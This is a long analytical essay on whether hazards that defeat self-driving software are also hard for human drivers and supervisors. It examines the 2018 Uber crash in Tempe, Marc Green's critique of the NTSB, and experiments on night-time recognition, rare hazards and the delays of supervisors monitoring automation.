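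The choice of calculation determines whether the average supervisor would have stopped in time. With 1.9 seconds available, the average driver in that experiment would have stopped before reaching Herzberg, but the average supervisor would not. With 2.7 seconds, both would have stopped, but the supervisor would have had only 0.3 seconds to spare, and brake lag would have used up some of that. These are averages, so many supervisors would have been slower. A vehicle in a simulator is also probably easier to notice than a pedestrian in a dark coat.

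The same arithmetic gives the distance at which a person would have needed to see Herzberg to stop in time. Stopping from 44 mph takes about 130 feet in all with a response time of 0.9 seconds, and about 225 feet with 2.4 seconds. The police officer saw the stand-in from 637 feet, so an unwarned supervisor, with the slower response, could have seen Herzberg at little more than a third of that distance and still have stopped. If the road had been as dark as the video, though, she would have become visible at about 125 feet, slightly too late to stop even with the faster response.

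A driver who took 3 seconds to start braking after reaching the straight would have been too late to stop, but would have hit the pedestrian at about 24 mph instead of 39. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time "to avoid the crash or mitigate the impact".

### Marc Green's case against the official findings

Green disagrees with the NTSB about what an attentive person could have done. *Death By Uber 4* concludes that "many or most" drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg, that very few supervisors would have avoided her even while watching the road, and that the supervisor's looking away therefore "had no effect on the outcome". If Green is right about ordinary drivers, the scene was hard for people as well as for Uber's software, and the crash supports the objection.

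Part of the argument is that Herzberg was hard to see. Her clothing was dark, the bicycle had no side reflectors, and its red frame would have been inconspicuous because red is hard to see in dim light. She also approached from the side, where people see less well. A page on Green's website, Visual Expert, describes a catch-22: a driver who is far enough away to stop comfortably sees only a small image of the pedestrian, and headlights don't reach very far. In *Death By Uber 1*, Green also calls the police estimates of sight distance and response time badly flawed. Green argues that the police applied standard methods without understanding them, and devotes the second part of the series to the estimates.

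This criticism of the police test is fair, since an officer looking for a stand-in is a poor substitute for a driver who expects an empty road. But the officer's figure of 637 feet would have to be about five times too long before an ordinary driver with a response time of 0.9 seconds would have been unable to stop. Even if that response time is optimistic and the driver needed 2 seconds, about 200 feet would have been enough, less than a third of the officer's figure. The NTSB also based its conclusion about the street lighting partly on investigators' own observations at the site. Herzberg's white shoes, which Green leaves out when describing her clothes, were the first part of her to become visible even in the underexposed video.

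Green argues more strongly from expectation, saying that a driver would not expect a pedestrian so far from an intersection, especially one who walked straight into the path of an approaching car. The history of the site gives this some support. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, four signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross, and no pedestrian had been injured on that stretch in ten years. A pedestrian in the road would have been a surprise at that moment, but the supervisor had reason to know it could happen. Uber had trained its supervisors to look for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and she told the NTSB that she routinely encountered jaywalkers. A count in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians in one day on about 500 feet of this road, which has no sidewalk there, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

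Green also says that the supervisor would have expected the car to alert her to take over if it met something it couldn't handle. She had some reason to expect this, because about 19 minutes earlier the car had warned her that the software was disengaging, and she had taken control 3 seconds later. However, Green treats the car as a finished Level 3 system, when it was a prototype whose software could fail without warning. Uber therefore told supervisors to watch the road continuously and keep their hands close to the wheel and a foot close to the brake.

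Long, uneventful monitoring makes people less alert and slower to respond, and the supervisor had already completed the route 72 times. Green also argues that the effect must be larger in real supervisors than in experiments, where sessions are short and participants know they are being tested. The 2.4-second average came from a session of only 40 minutes. A supervisor with a few hundred hours of such work, looking at the road but barely taking it in, might well have needed more than 2.7 seconds.

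This is plausible, and the NTSB did not really address it. The agency described at length how poorly people monitor reliable automation, but in its timing analysis it assessed what an attentive driver would have done. However, this kind of slowness would also delay a supervisor's response to a brightly lit pedestrian at noon, so it is not shared difficulty. Green's claims about supervisors could be entirely correct even if Herzberg was not especially hard to see.

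Green's conclusions also vary in strength. The number of ordinary drivers who would have failed to avoid her is "some" in the introduction to the fourth part and "many or most" in its conclusion. In the third part, Green concedes that the odds of avoiding the collision, though very low, would "doubtless have been higher" if the supervisor had been watching the road, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that looking away had no effect. The evidence best fits the weakest of these statements. Some attentive drivers, and a larger share of attentive supervisors, would probably have hit her, but most people who were watching the road would probably have stopped or at least slowed considerably.

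### The same scene with other software

It was also possible for a machine to detect Herzberg. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision, including one with a pedestrian. Uber disabled this function whenever its prototype software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

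Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done. It kept the car's known position and speed but tried 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle, because small differences in her movement affected when the system would predict a collision. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

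The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it can't show that Volvo's camera would have recognised Herzberg in that light. The system also had a stated upper limit of 43 mph for pedestrians, and the car was travelling slightly faster when the simulated braking began. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the result some support. Thatcham sent the same model of car at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

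Uber ran a more direct comparison by feeding the sensor data from the crash into the September 2018 version of its software. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran the test itself and knew which case the software had to pass, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle an unfamiliar scene. But it does show that the original sensor data contained enough information to avoid Herzberg, and that the failure lay in how the March software processed that data.

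The crash is therefore poor evidence for shared difficulty. The scene was hard for one version of Uber's software, partly because Herzberg's shape was unusual but mostly because of design choices about tracking, jaywalkers and braking. It was probably harder than average for people too, since it was dark and she was crossing where few would expect her. If so, the case fits a positive covariance between the two difficulties, but a single crash can't show how large that covariance is. The supervisor would also have failed in daylight, for the same reason.

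Distraction explains the supervisor's failure far better than poor visibility does. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poorer monitoring that develops when a system rarely fails. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency. Green objects that this still puts most of the blame on the person with the least power to change the arrangement. The objection has considerable merit. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It also seldom checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the supervisor, although its few checks had caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rules in less than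 a year.

Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which its software was driving, and the car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Apparently either the software or other supervisors had coped with jaywalkers. The records do not show how often a supervisor stepped in, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the software's failures people caught.

Uber's changes after the crash mostly addressed its software and supervision. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking and braked without the one-second delay. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, and added a camera that triggered a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which would help more than the other changes if a pedestrian really was hard to see. The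 same car could stop in about 23 feet from 25 mph.

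## How late drivers recognise dark, hidden and unexpected hazards

Experiments on people driving without automation come closer than the Tempe crash to measuring h(x), the chance that a person misses the hazard in a given scene. Most of these experiments measure the distance at which drivers recognise a hazard or how quickly they respond, because a driver who recognises a hazard too late to avoid it has in effect missed it.

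Drivers do worst when a pedestrian wears dark clothes on an unlit road, and when they can see an object but can't tell what it is. They respond quickly once a hidden hazard appears, so hidden hazards cause collisions mainly by leaving too little time. In laboratory tests, making hazards rare can double the rate at which people miss them. Mild distraction has a much smaller effect, at least on drivers who are already looking for pedestrians.

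### Pedestrians in the dark

In *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs* (Black, Brough and colleagues, 2023), 14 young drivers with normal vision circled a closed, unlit road in Queensland with low-beam headlights. Two experimenters walked on the spot at the roadside, and the drivers tapped a pad as soon as they recognised a pedestrian. The right-hand column gives the times for a car travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second.

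| Pedestrian's clothing | Average recognition distance | Time to reach the pedestrian at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Black top and trousers | 35 metres | 2.1 seconds |
| Fluorescent yellow top, black trousers | 54 metres | 3.2 seconds |
| Sports clothing with some reflective material | 74 metres | 4.4 seconds |
| Reflective strips on the moving joints | 135 metres | 8.1 seconds |

Fluorescent material needs the ultraviolet light in daylight, so it helps little at night. Reflective strips on the knees, ankles, elbows and wrists work much better because people readily recognise how a person walks, even when they can see little else.

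Black and colleagues give 45 metres as the stopping distance from 60 km/h on a dry road. That fits 25 metres travelled during a 1.5-second response and 20 metres of braking. Visual Expert gives 1.5 seconds as a normal response time when a pedestrian enters the lane. A driver who recognised the pedestrian in black at 35 metres and took 1.5 seconds to start braking would have 10 of the 20 metres needed to stop. Braking over half the distance removes half the car's kinetic energy, so the car would hit the pedestrian at 60/√2, or about 42 km/h.

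This calculation counts part of the response twice, though, because the drivers had already noticed and identified the pedestrian by the time they tapped the pad. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses*, allow 0.75 seconds for a driver to move a foot to the brake and start braking firmly. With that figure, the car travels 12.5 metres before it brakes and stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian. The average driver in the experiment would therefore have only just stopped in time at 60 km/h.

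At 60 km/h, many drivers would not stop until well past the pedestrian. Drivers recognised black clothing at about 35 metres on average, but the standard deviation was about 24 metres, so a recognition distance of 11 metres was only one standard deviation below the average. At that speed, a car covers 11 metres in 0.7 seconds, before the driver could brake. At 40 km/h, even with the full 1.5-second response time, the car would stop in about 26 metres, leaving the average driver 9 metres to spare. A lower speed can therefore make the same pedestrian, in the same light, a manageable hazard.

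These distances show that on an unlit road, even a sober, young, attentive driver who expects pedestrians can have trouble stopping in time from an ordinary urban speed. They don't apply directly to Tempe, where the street had working lights.

Older drivers recognise pedestrians at much shorter distances. Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell (2014), in *Seeing pedestrians at night*, tested 20 drivers with an average age of 24 and 12 with an average age of 72, again on a closed road with low beams. The pedestrians always wore reflective clothing, and the younger group recognised them at 251 metres on average and the older group at 129 metres. Both distances leave ample room to stop, but if age also halved the distance for black clothing, an older driver would recognise the pedestrian at about 18 metres, roughly one second away at 60 km/h. All 12 older drivers met the legal standard for eyesight, and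 their average visual acuity was slightly better than 6/6 (20/20). Sensitivity to motion predicted recognition distance better than acuity did.

Wood and colleagues also gave the drivers sums to do on some laps. The average recognition distance was 208 metres with no sums, 219 metres when the sums came through a speaker and 190 metres when they appeared on a dashboard monitor. Age and clothing had much larger effects. But the drivers knew they had to look for pedestrians, and glancing briefly at a pair of numbers is much less distracting than using a phone.

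### Hidden hazards and when to start the clock

A driver cannot respond to a child behind a parked van until some part of the child comes into view, so response time should be measured from that moment. If an investigator measures it from when the child leaves the kerb, a driver who braked promptly will seem slow, because the result includes time when the van hid the child.

Drivers respond quickly to hazards that appear suddenly. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) reports several trials in a driving simulator at the British transport laboratory TRL. On their first run, before they had learned what the trial was about, drivers braked an average of 0.85 seconds after a pedestrian or car emerged into their path, and 85% braked within about a second.

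Drivers may have too little time to react to a hazard that was hidden from view. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes 80 simulated collisions between vehicles whose drivers at first could not see each other, nearly all during a left turn across oncoming traffic. The drivers could see each other for an average of 1.65 seconds before impact. Subtracting an average response time of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds leaves 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve. Because the simulation selected cases that ended in a collision, it does not show how often occlusion leaves drivers so little time.

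Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who responds in 0.85 seconds has about 8 metres left for braking and, braking at 7 metres per second squared, hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. If the driver had slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van, the car would have stopped in about 12 metres. For hidden hazards, then, h(x) depends more on whether the driver slows down before the hazard appears than on how fast the driver recognises it.

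It is harder to decide when to start measuring response time if the person was visible all along. Toxopeus, Attalla and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians*, had 50 drivers in a daytime simulator pass two people talking on the far sidewalk, one of whom suddenly ran across the road. Drivers responded an average of 1.46 seconds after the pedestrian stepped onto the road, and four hit the pedestrian. However, the sidewalk was 3.6 metres from the road and the pedestrian ran at 12 km/h, so the run began at least a second before that step. Measured from the start of the run, the average response time was about 2.5 seconds. One driver braked only 0.25 seconds after the step, far too soon to be reacting to it.

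Coley and colleagues found an even longer delay in another trial, where drivers approached a stationary vehicle that was visible from far away. The drivers took 3.52 seconds on average to brake, four times as long as for hazards that emerged suddenly. Differences in alertness are unlikely to explain this, since a distant car is not obviously a hazard until the driver can tell that it isn't moving.

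Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, offer an explanation that fits both results. A driver on a fast road expects the car ahead to be moving. If it is stationary, its image grows faster than the driver expects, which is weak evidence that it has stopped when it is far away and strong evidence when it is close. The driver gradually revises the belief that the car is moving and responds once enough contrary evidence has built up. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that response time should be measured from when the first surprising evidence appears, which may be some time after the object becomes visible. A child running into the road contradicts the driver's expectations almost at once, so the response is fast.

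Drivers sometimes have a reason to wait before responding. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line. The other driver may well correct the error, and swerving too early could make things worse. But waiting leaves less time to act, so how long a driver should wait depends on the time left before impact and the room to escape. A single standard response time would therefore be misleading for these conflicts.

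On this account, darkness and ambiguity both delay people by slowing the build-up of evidence, even if they are looking straight at the hazard.

Engström's model also gives some idea of how an attentive driver would do in crashes generally. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, use it to build a benchmark driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. They cite an earlier analysis of reconstructed fatal crashes in which this driver, responding to someone else's surprising action, removed 84% of the risk of serious injury. This suggests most of those crashes were not too hard for a person who was watching. But the benchmark is generous because it takes the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a real driver has to choose between them. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human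 population drives this well, because everyone looks away sometimes. The analysis also used crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the 84% may not hold for scenes where software fails.

### Rare hazards

People often miss things they seldom encounter, even when they are in plain view. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether this applies to road hazards. Participants watched dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and said whether each showed a hazard that would require a response. The hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals. The same people did the task on two days, once when hazards were common and once when they were rare.

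| Experiment | Hazards missed when common | Hazards missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Told after every clip whether they were right (50% or 4% hazards) | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Allowed to correct slips of the finger (50% or 4%) | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Told only when they missed a hazard (50% or 4%) | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Not told after each clip (50% or 4%) | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Told after every clip (10% or 1%) | 36.6% | 56.9% |

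The participants could still tell hazardous clips from safe ones about as well as before, but they now wanted more evidence to report a hazard. In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% while misses rose, as one would expect if people had become more reluctant to report hazards.

Their reluctance came largely from the feedback they got after each clip. Without it, the difference between common and rare hazards was small and not statistically significant. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that real drivers also get a kind of feedback, because they often notice afterwards that they didn't need to brake. A driver who has noticed this many times may hesitate when braking is necessary.

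Before the test with 1% and 10% hazards, half of the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them, but this half did no better than the others. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that earlier attempts to reduce it have mostly failed.

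The miss rates are too high to apply to driving, where people usually see a hazard for longer than a third of a second. The 1% condition also gave each participant only five hazards to find. The increase in the miss rate from common to rare hazards is more informative than the rates themselves, and it appeared in 54 of the 64 people who received full feedback.

This result supports the objection less than it first seems to, because the experiment varied how often hazards of any kind occurred, not whether a particular hazard was unusual. If rarity raised a driver's miss rate by the same amount in every scene, it would add nothing to the covariance, just like uniform inattention.

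Rarity may do more harm in some scenes than in others. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Beanland and colleagues in which drivers had to report every bus and motorcycle they saw. The drivers were slower to notice whichever type was rare, so an unusual kind of road user can be noticed late even when traffic is common.

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined the clip results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. With full feedback, making hazards rare raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the quarter of hazards that looked least dangerous and by 12 points for the quarter that looked most dangerous. The difference between these increases was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When participants could correct slips, the increases were 37 and 6 points, and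 the difference was significant. If less obvious hazards are also harder for software, rarity would increase the overlap between human and software failures. Rarity still at least doubled the miss rate for the most dangerous-looking quarter.

Software misses rare hazards for a different reason. A network trained on very few examples of people pushing loaded bicycles may never have learned to recognise them. The people in these experiments knew what hazards looked like but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Their miss rate also changed between sessions, whereas a finished network does not become less likely to report a hazard after a week with few of them. A hazard can also be common in the training data but rare for the driver, since a developer can add thousands of simulated examples of an odd vehicle without making it any more familiar to the person in the driver's seat. Still,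 the two miss rates covary as long as they rise in the same scenes, even if they rise for different reasons.

### Ambiguous objects and forewarned drivers

Muttart and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hung reflective balls in the path of drivers at night. All the drivers who knew about the ball identified it, at an average distance of 193 metres. More than 70% of those who did not know about it failed to respond, and the rest responded at an average distance of less than 15 metres. Two thirds of the drivers who failed to respond said they had seen the ball, but they saw it only as a light and had no reason to brake.

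This is the clearest case of people missing a visible object, and it shows how badly results from forewarned test subjects can overstate ordinary performance. The police officer in the Tempe visibility test was forewarned in much the same way. A reflective ball is an extreme case, however, because it looks like nothing that belongs on a road. Forewarned drivers know to look for a point of light that would otherwise mean nothing to them.

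The overstatement is smaller for animals. Muttart and colleagues used recordings from a study of nearly 3,100 American drivers in their own cars, and found that drivers who met a deer at night were braking firmly by the time they were about 25 metres away. Recognition distances in test-track studies with deer or moose targets were 1.7 to 4.9 times as long. But the track studies recorded the moment of recognition, while the drivers on the road had already moved a foot and begun to brake, which Muttart and colleagues estimate takes about 12 metres of travel. Adding this to the 25 metres reduces the range to roughly 1.2 to 3.3 times.

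Even that figure is probably too high. The road recordings included only emergencies, so they left out drivers who saw a deer early and slowed gently. Some deer may also have run out from the roadside too late for anyone to respond sooner. The largest ratio came from a study in which drivers approached a moose decoy at 10 to 15 km/h and stopped as soon as they could see it.

Forewarning seems to help drivers less when pedestrians wear dark clothes. Muttart and colleagues cite open-road studies that found average recognition distances of about 32 metres for dark objects and less than 20 metres for a pedestrian in black. For the forewarned drivers on Black and colleagues' track, the distance was 35 metres. The comparison is rough because the roads, headlights and targets differed, but it makes sense that knowing what to look for helps more with a bright object that is hard to interpret than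 with a dark one that is hard to see.

Even with better headlights, a driver may not notice an object they aren't looking for. In experiments by Graf and Krebs that *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* reviews, drivers did not know they would pass a small carton, a car muffler, a rabbit skin and a model pedestrian. They detected the objects only slightly earlier with high beams than with low beams.

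Forewarned drivers recognise hazards from farther away and also respond to them faster. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports two experiments in which participants watched road videos and heard a warning just as a hazard began. They responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every video contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did, which is still far more often than hazards occur on real roads.

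Forewarned drivers recognised a dark pedestrian from perhaps one to two times as far away as ordinary drivers would, but a reflective ball from more than ten times as far. These figures support Muttart and colleagues in rejecting a simple correction proposed by some researchers, that drivers who aren't expecting an object recognise it at half the distance of those who are.

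## How supervisors respond when automation misses a hazard without warning

The drivers in the experiments above steered and braked for themselves, so they could not be misled by an automated system's failure to react. To measure that effect, researchers stage a silent failure in a simulator or on a test track and record whether and how soon the supervisor steps in.

Supervisors respond about 0.6 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers in the experiments that compare them directly. It is much less clear whether a hard scene impairs supervisors' responses more than manual drivers' responses, and few experiments have examined this. The most direct one found no extra impairment, but its night scenes were fairly easy and its drivers knew the car would not react to hazards. If hard scenes do impair supervisors more, tests on manual drivers will understate how often the automation and its supervisor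 both fail.

### Crashing into an object in plain view

Victor and colleagues ran experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. The drivers supervised an automated car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car ahead swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about 3 seconds away. In the first experiment, with 30 drivers, the automated car braked by itself. Only one driver started to steer before it braked, and another was asleep.

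For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. All got reminders if they looked away from the road for too long, and 30 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about supervising the car. The rest had half an hour of training, which covered objects in the road that the car would not detect.

| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
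|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 15 | 5 (33%) |

The groups are too small for the differences between them to mean much. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 with hands-on reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without, but the margin of error on that difference is about 22 percentage points either way. Seven of the nine who crashed despite the reminders had their hands on the wheel shortly before the crash, so holding the wheel does not guarantee a response. The study leaves open whether it helps. A 2025 experiment by Hussain and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, found that drivers responded faster to a silent failure with their hands on the wheel.

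In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings and found that the object was fully visible for the last 2.5 seconds, so poor visibility does not explain these crashes. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds.

Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, and none of the other 30 did. The typical low-trust driver started to steer about 0.6 seconds after the object came fully into view, and the typical high-trust driver after about 1.4 seconds. Ten of the 21 who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. One driver had been about to steer, "but I did not because I thought the car would steer away".

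Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have cited trust to explain a crash that had another cause. Inattention also played a part. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Among the trained drivers, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in the last 5 seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash.

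The object was also hidden for part of the approach. Drivers could first see it from a curve, when they were 11 seconds away according to Pipkorn and colleagues and 14 according to Victor and colleagues, but the car ahead then hid it again. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it until the car ahead swerved, although they had been looking in its direction.

The study had no group of manual drivers, so it can't show how many people would have crashed without automation. Probably few would have, because at 70 km/h the driver had nearly 60 metres, enough to stop if they began braking hard within 1.5 seconds, and no other traffic prevented them from steering around the object.

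The two objects give a small hint about how difficulty affects drivers' responses. Drivers first showed surprise about 8.5 seconds before reaching the balloon car but only 6.5 seconds before reaching the smaller bag. They steered at similar times, though, and 8 of the 30 trained drivers crashed in each case. Noticing the bag 2 seconds later did little harm because drivers still had several seconds to spare, and many spent them waiting to see what the car would do. A driver who first recognises a pedestrian in the dark 2 seconds before reaching them would not have that spare time.

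### The car's record before it fails

Victor and colleagues also made the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before the 16 drivers with the manual met the garbage bag. Six of the 16 did not steer back. Five of the 16 then hit the bag, so seeing the car make one mistake apparently did not put the group on guard. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a 2021 review, cites an experiment in which 75% of participants failed to keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

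Fu and colleagues (2020) varied the car's reliability more directly. As Green describes it, people supervised a simulated car that had to judge whether pedestrians walking beside the road were about to cross. When the car missed some who crossed, supervisors stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided collisions. When the car identified every crossing pedestrian until a single miss at the end, most supervisors did not stop it from hitting that pedestrian.

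The pedestrians' task was the same in both conditions, so the contrast is mainly evidence about supervisors' expectations, not about hard scenes. But unexpected failures and hard scenes will tend to occur together, because as developers fix the easier failures, the remaining ones occur in harder scenes and after longer periods without trouble.

Supervisors may do better when they can tell which situations the car handles badly. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise conditions in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed how they monitored the road before those failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took control sooner than for failures they could not predict. This supports Templeton's suggestion that supervisors can become more careful in a scene known to trouble the car. Such knowledge helps less with edge cases that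 nobody has yet identified. Knowing a limitation is also not always enough, since Victor and colleagues' trained drivers crashed about as often as those who had only read the manual.

The 2026 motorcycle experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, examined how drivers share the steering with the car. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and made eight automated runs each, at a fixed 50 km/h and without pedals. In every run the car steered towards a motorcycle it had supposedly failed to detect. In one mode the driver and the car always both applied force to the wheel, while in the other the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough.

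Drivers responded later in the second mode, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came closer to a collision. Part of this delay could come from how the researchers measured it. In the shared mode, they counted a response once the driver's force opposed the car's, which might happen before the driver had noticed the motorcycle. Drivers who responded later also tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The experiment cannot show how supervisors compare with manual drivers, because each participant's only test run without automation contained no failure.

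### How much supervision slows people down

In *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car*, Merat and Jamson compared manual drivers with supervisors during several critical simulator events. One event produced the 1.5-second difference that Green applied to Tempe, and Green reports that supervisors were significantly slower in the others too. Some of the delay was the time supervisors needed to reach the controls, because they had taken their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

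An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, discussed by Pipkorn and colleagues, largely rules out that explanation. Some drivers used adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead, and others used ordinary cruise control, which does not. Neither group needed to keep a foot on the accelerator. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system silently failed, its users braked later than the other group. They seem to have let the car ahead loom larger before braking because they expected the system to slow down.

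Lee and colleagues found a similar delay in a simulator. The 48 drivers braked or steered later when supervising automation than when driving manually, by 0.97 seconds for a pedestrian from the left, 0.64 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and 1.05 seconds for an oncoming car turning across the road. Supervisors looked at these hazards just as early as manual drivers did, so the delay came between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

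The gap is surprising because Lee and colleagues had told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to hazards. The researchers suggest that drivers may still have expected it to react, or waited until the last moment. Reaching for the controls could also explain some of the gap, since the automated drives were hands-off.

### Whether hard scenes cost supervisors more

Testing this requires at least four conditions: manual driving and supervision, each in an easy scene and a hard one. Most experiments have only some of them. Victor and colleagues tested supervisors with visible objects. Merat and Jamson's published comparison covers manual and automated driving across events, but not easy and hard versions of the same event.

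Wang and colleagues compared easy and hard scenes, but only for supervisors. In a simulator, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures, half of the drivers by day and half at night. Three of the hazards were visible from the start and three were hidden at first. Three quarters of the drivers had displays showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both. The displays seemed to help mainly by improving drivers' awareness of the scene.

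The supervisors did not take over in 32 of the 218 failures with a reported outcome (about 15%). After adjusting for the drivers' own ratings of awareness and safety, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones. The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were only 32 missed takeovers. Takeovers also came 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards.

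Some of the drivers who took over might still have crashed. The researchers counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and the simulator paused at that moment. On average, this was only 1.1 seconds before the car would have collided.

Wang and colleagues also measured muscle activity in the forearm and calf, and found that drivers were more likely to prepare to act at night. This resembles the extra vigilance that Templeton expects in difficult scenes, but it did not make up for the darkness. The researchers write in their discussion that drivers reported greater awareness at night, but the ratings in their results were slightly lower at night. Manual drivers would probably have done worse at night too, so the experiment doesn't show that darkness is a special problem for supervisors.

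In Lee and colleagues' experiment, each participant drove through simulated city streets in all four combinations of day or night and manual or automated driving. The automation held the lane and a speed of 30 mph. The table shows how many seconds remained before a collision when drivers first braked or steered, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Hazard | Manual, day | Manual, night | Supervising, day | Supervising, night |
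|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrian from the right | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Oncoming car turning | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Supervisors had 0.7 to 1.2 seconds less time left than manual drivers in every row. Night made little difference to either group, and there was no significant interaction, meaning no clear sign that night reduced supervisors' time more than manual drivers'. If anything, supervisors had slightly more time left at night for two of the three hazards.

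This is the best evidence that night does not affect supervisors more than manual drivers, but it is not strong. For the pedestrian from the left, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with night shrinking a supervisor's margin by 17% more than a manual driver's. That is about half a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres.

The night scenes also seem to have been too easy. Streetlights and headlights lit the road. Drivers first looked at the pedestrian from the left 0.45 seconds later at night than by day, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For the other two hazards that developed, they looked about as early at night as by day. If darkness barely delays drivers' first looks, an experiment can't show whether automation makes its effect worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that visibility may not have been poor enough to produce the interaction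 they expected.

Even a precise finding of no interaction in response times would not rule out one in crashes, because a crash depends on whether the total delay exceeds the time available. Suppose that a driver has 3 seconds to respond. In an easy scene a manual driver takes 1 second on average, while supervision adds 1 second and darkness adds another second for everyone. If response times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, the chances of responding too late are:

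| | Easy scene | Dark scene |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driver | 0.2% | 8% |
| Supervisor | 8% | 50% |

In this invented example, darkness slows both people equally but raises the manual driver's chance of failure by about 7 percentage points and the supervisor's by about 42. The pattern is general when delays add up and time is short. In the earlier formula, s(x), the amount the car's silence adds to the supervisor's miss rate, would then be largest in the scenes where the software is also most likely to fail. The measured delay of around a second is therefore more worrying for hard scenes than the lack of an interaction suggests.

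Another reason hidden hazards may be worse for supervisors is that a supervisor usually leaves the speed to the car and so may not slow down in advance. Lee and colleagues included pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped, so no response was necessary. Their model implies that, at night, a typical manual driver had a 23% chance of braking or steering for the pedestrian on the left, compared with 6% for a typical supervisor. By day the figures were about 50% and 13%. Omitting this precaution is much more dangerous when a child runs out from behind a van than when a pedestrian stays on the kerb.

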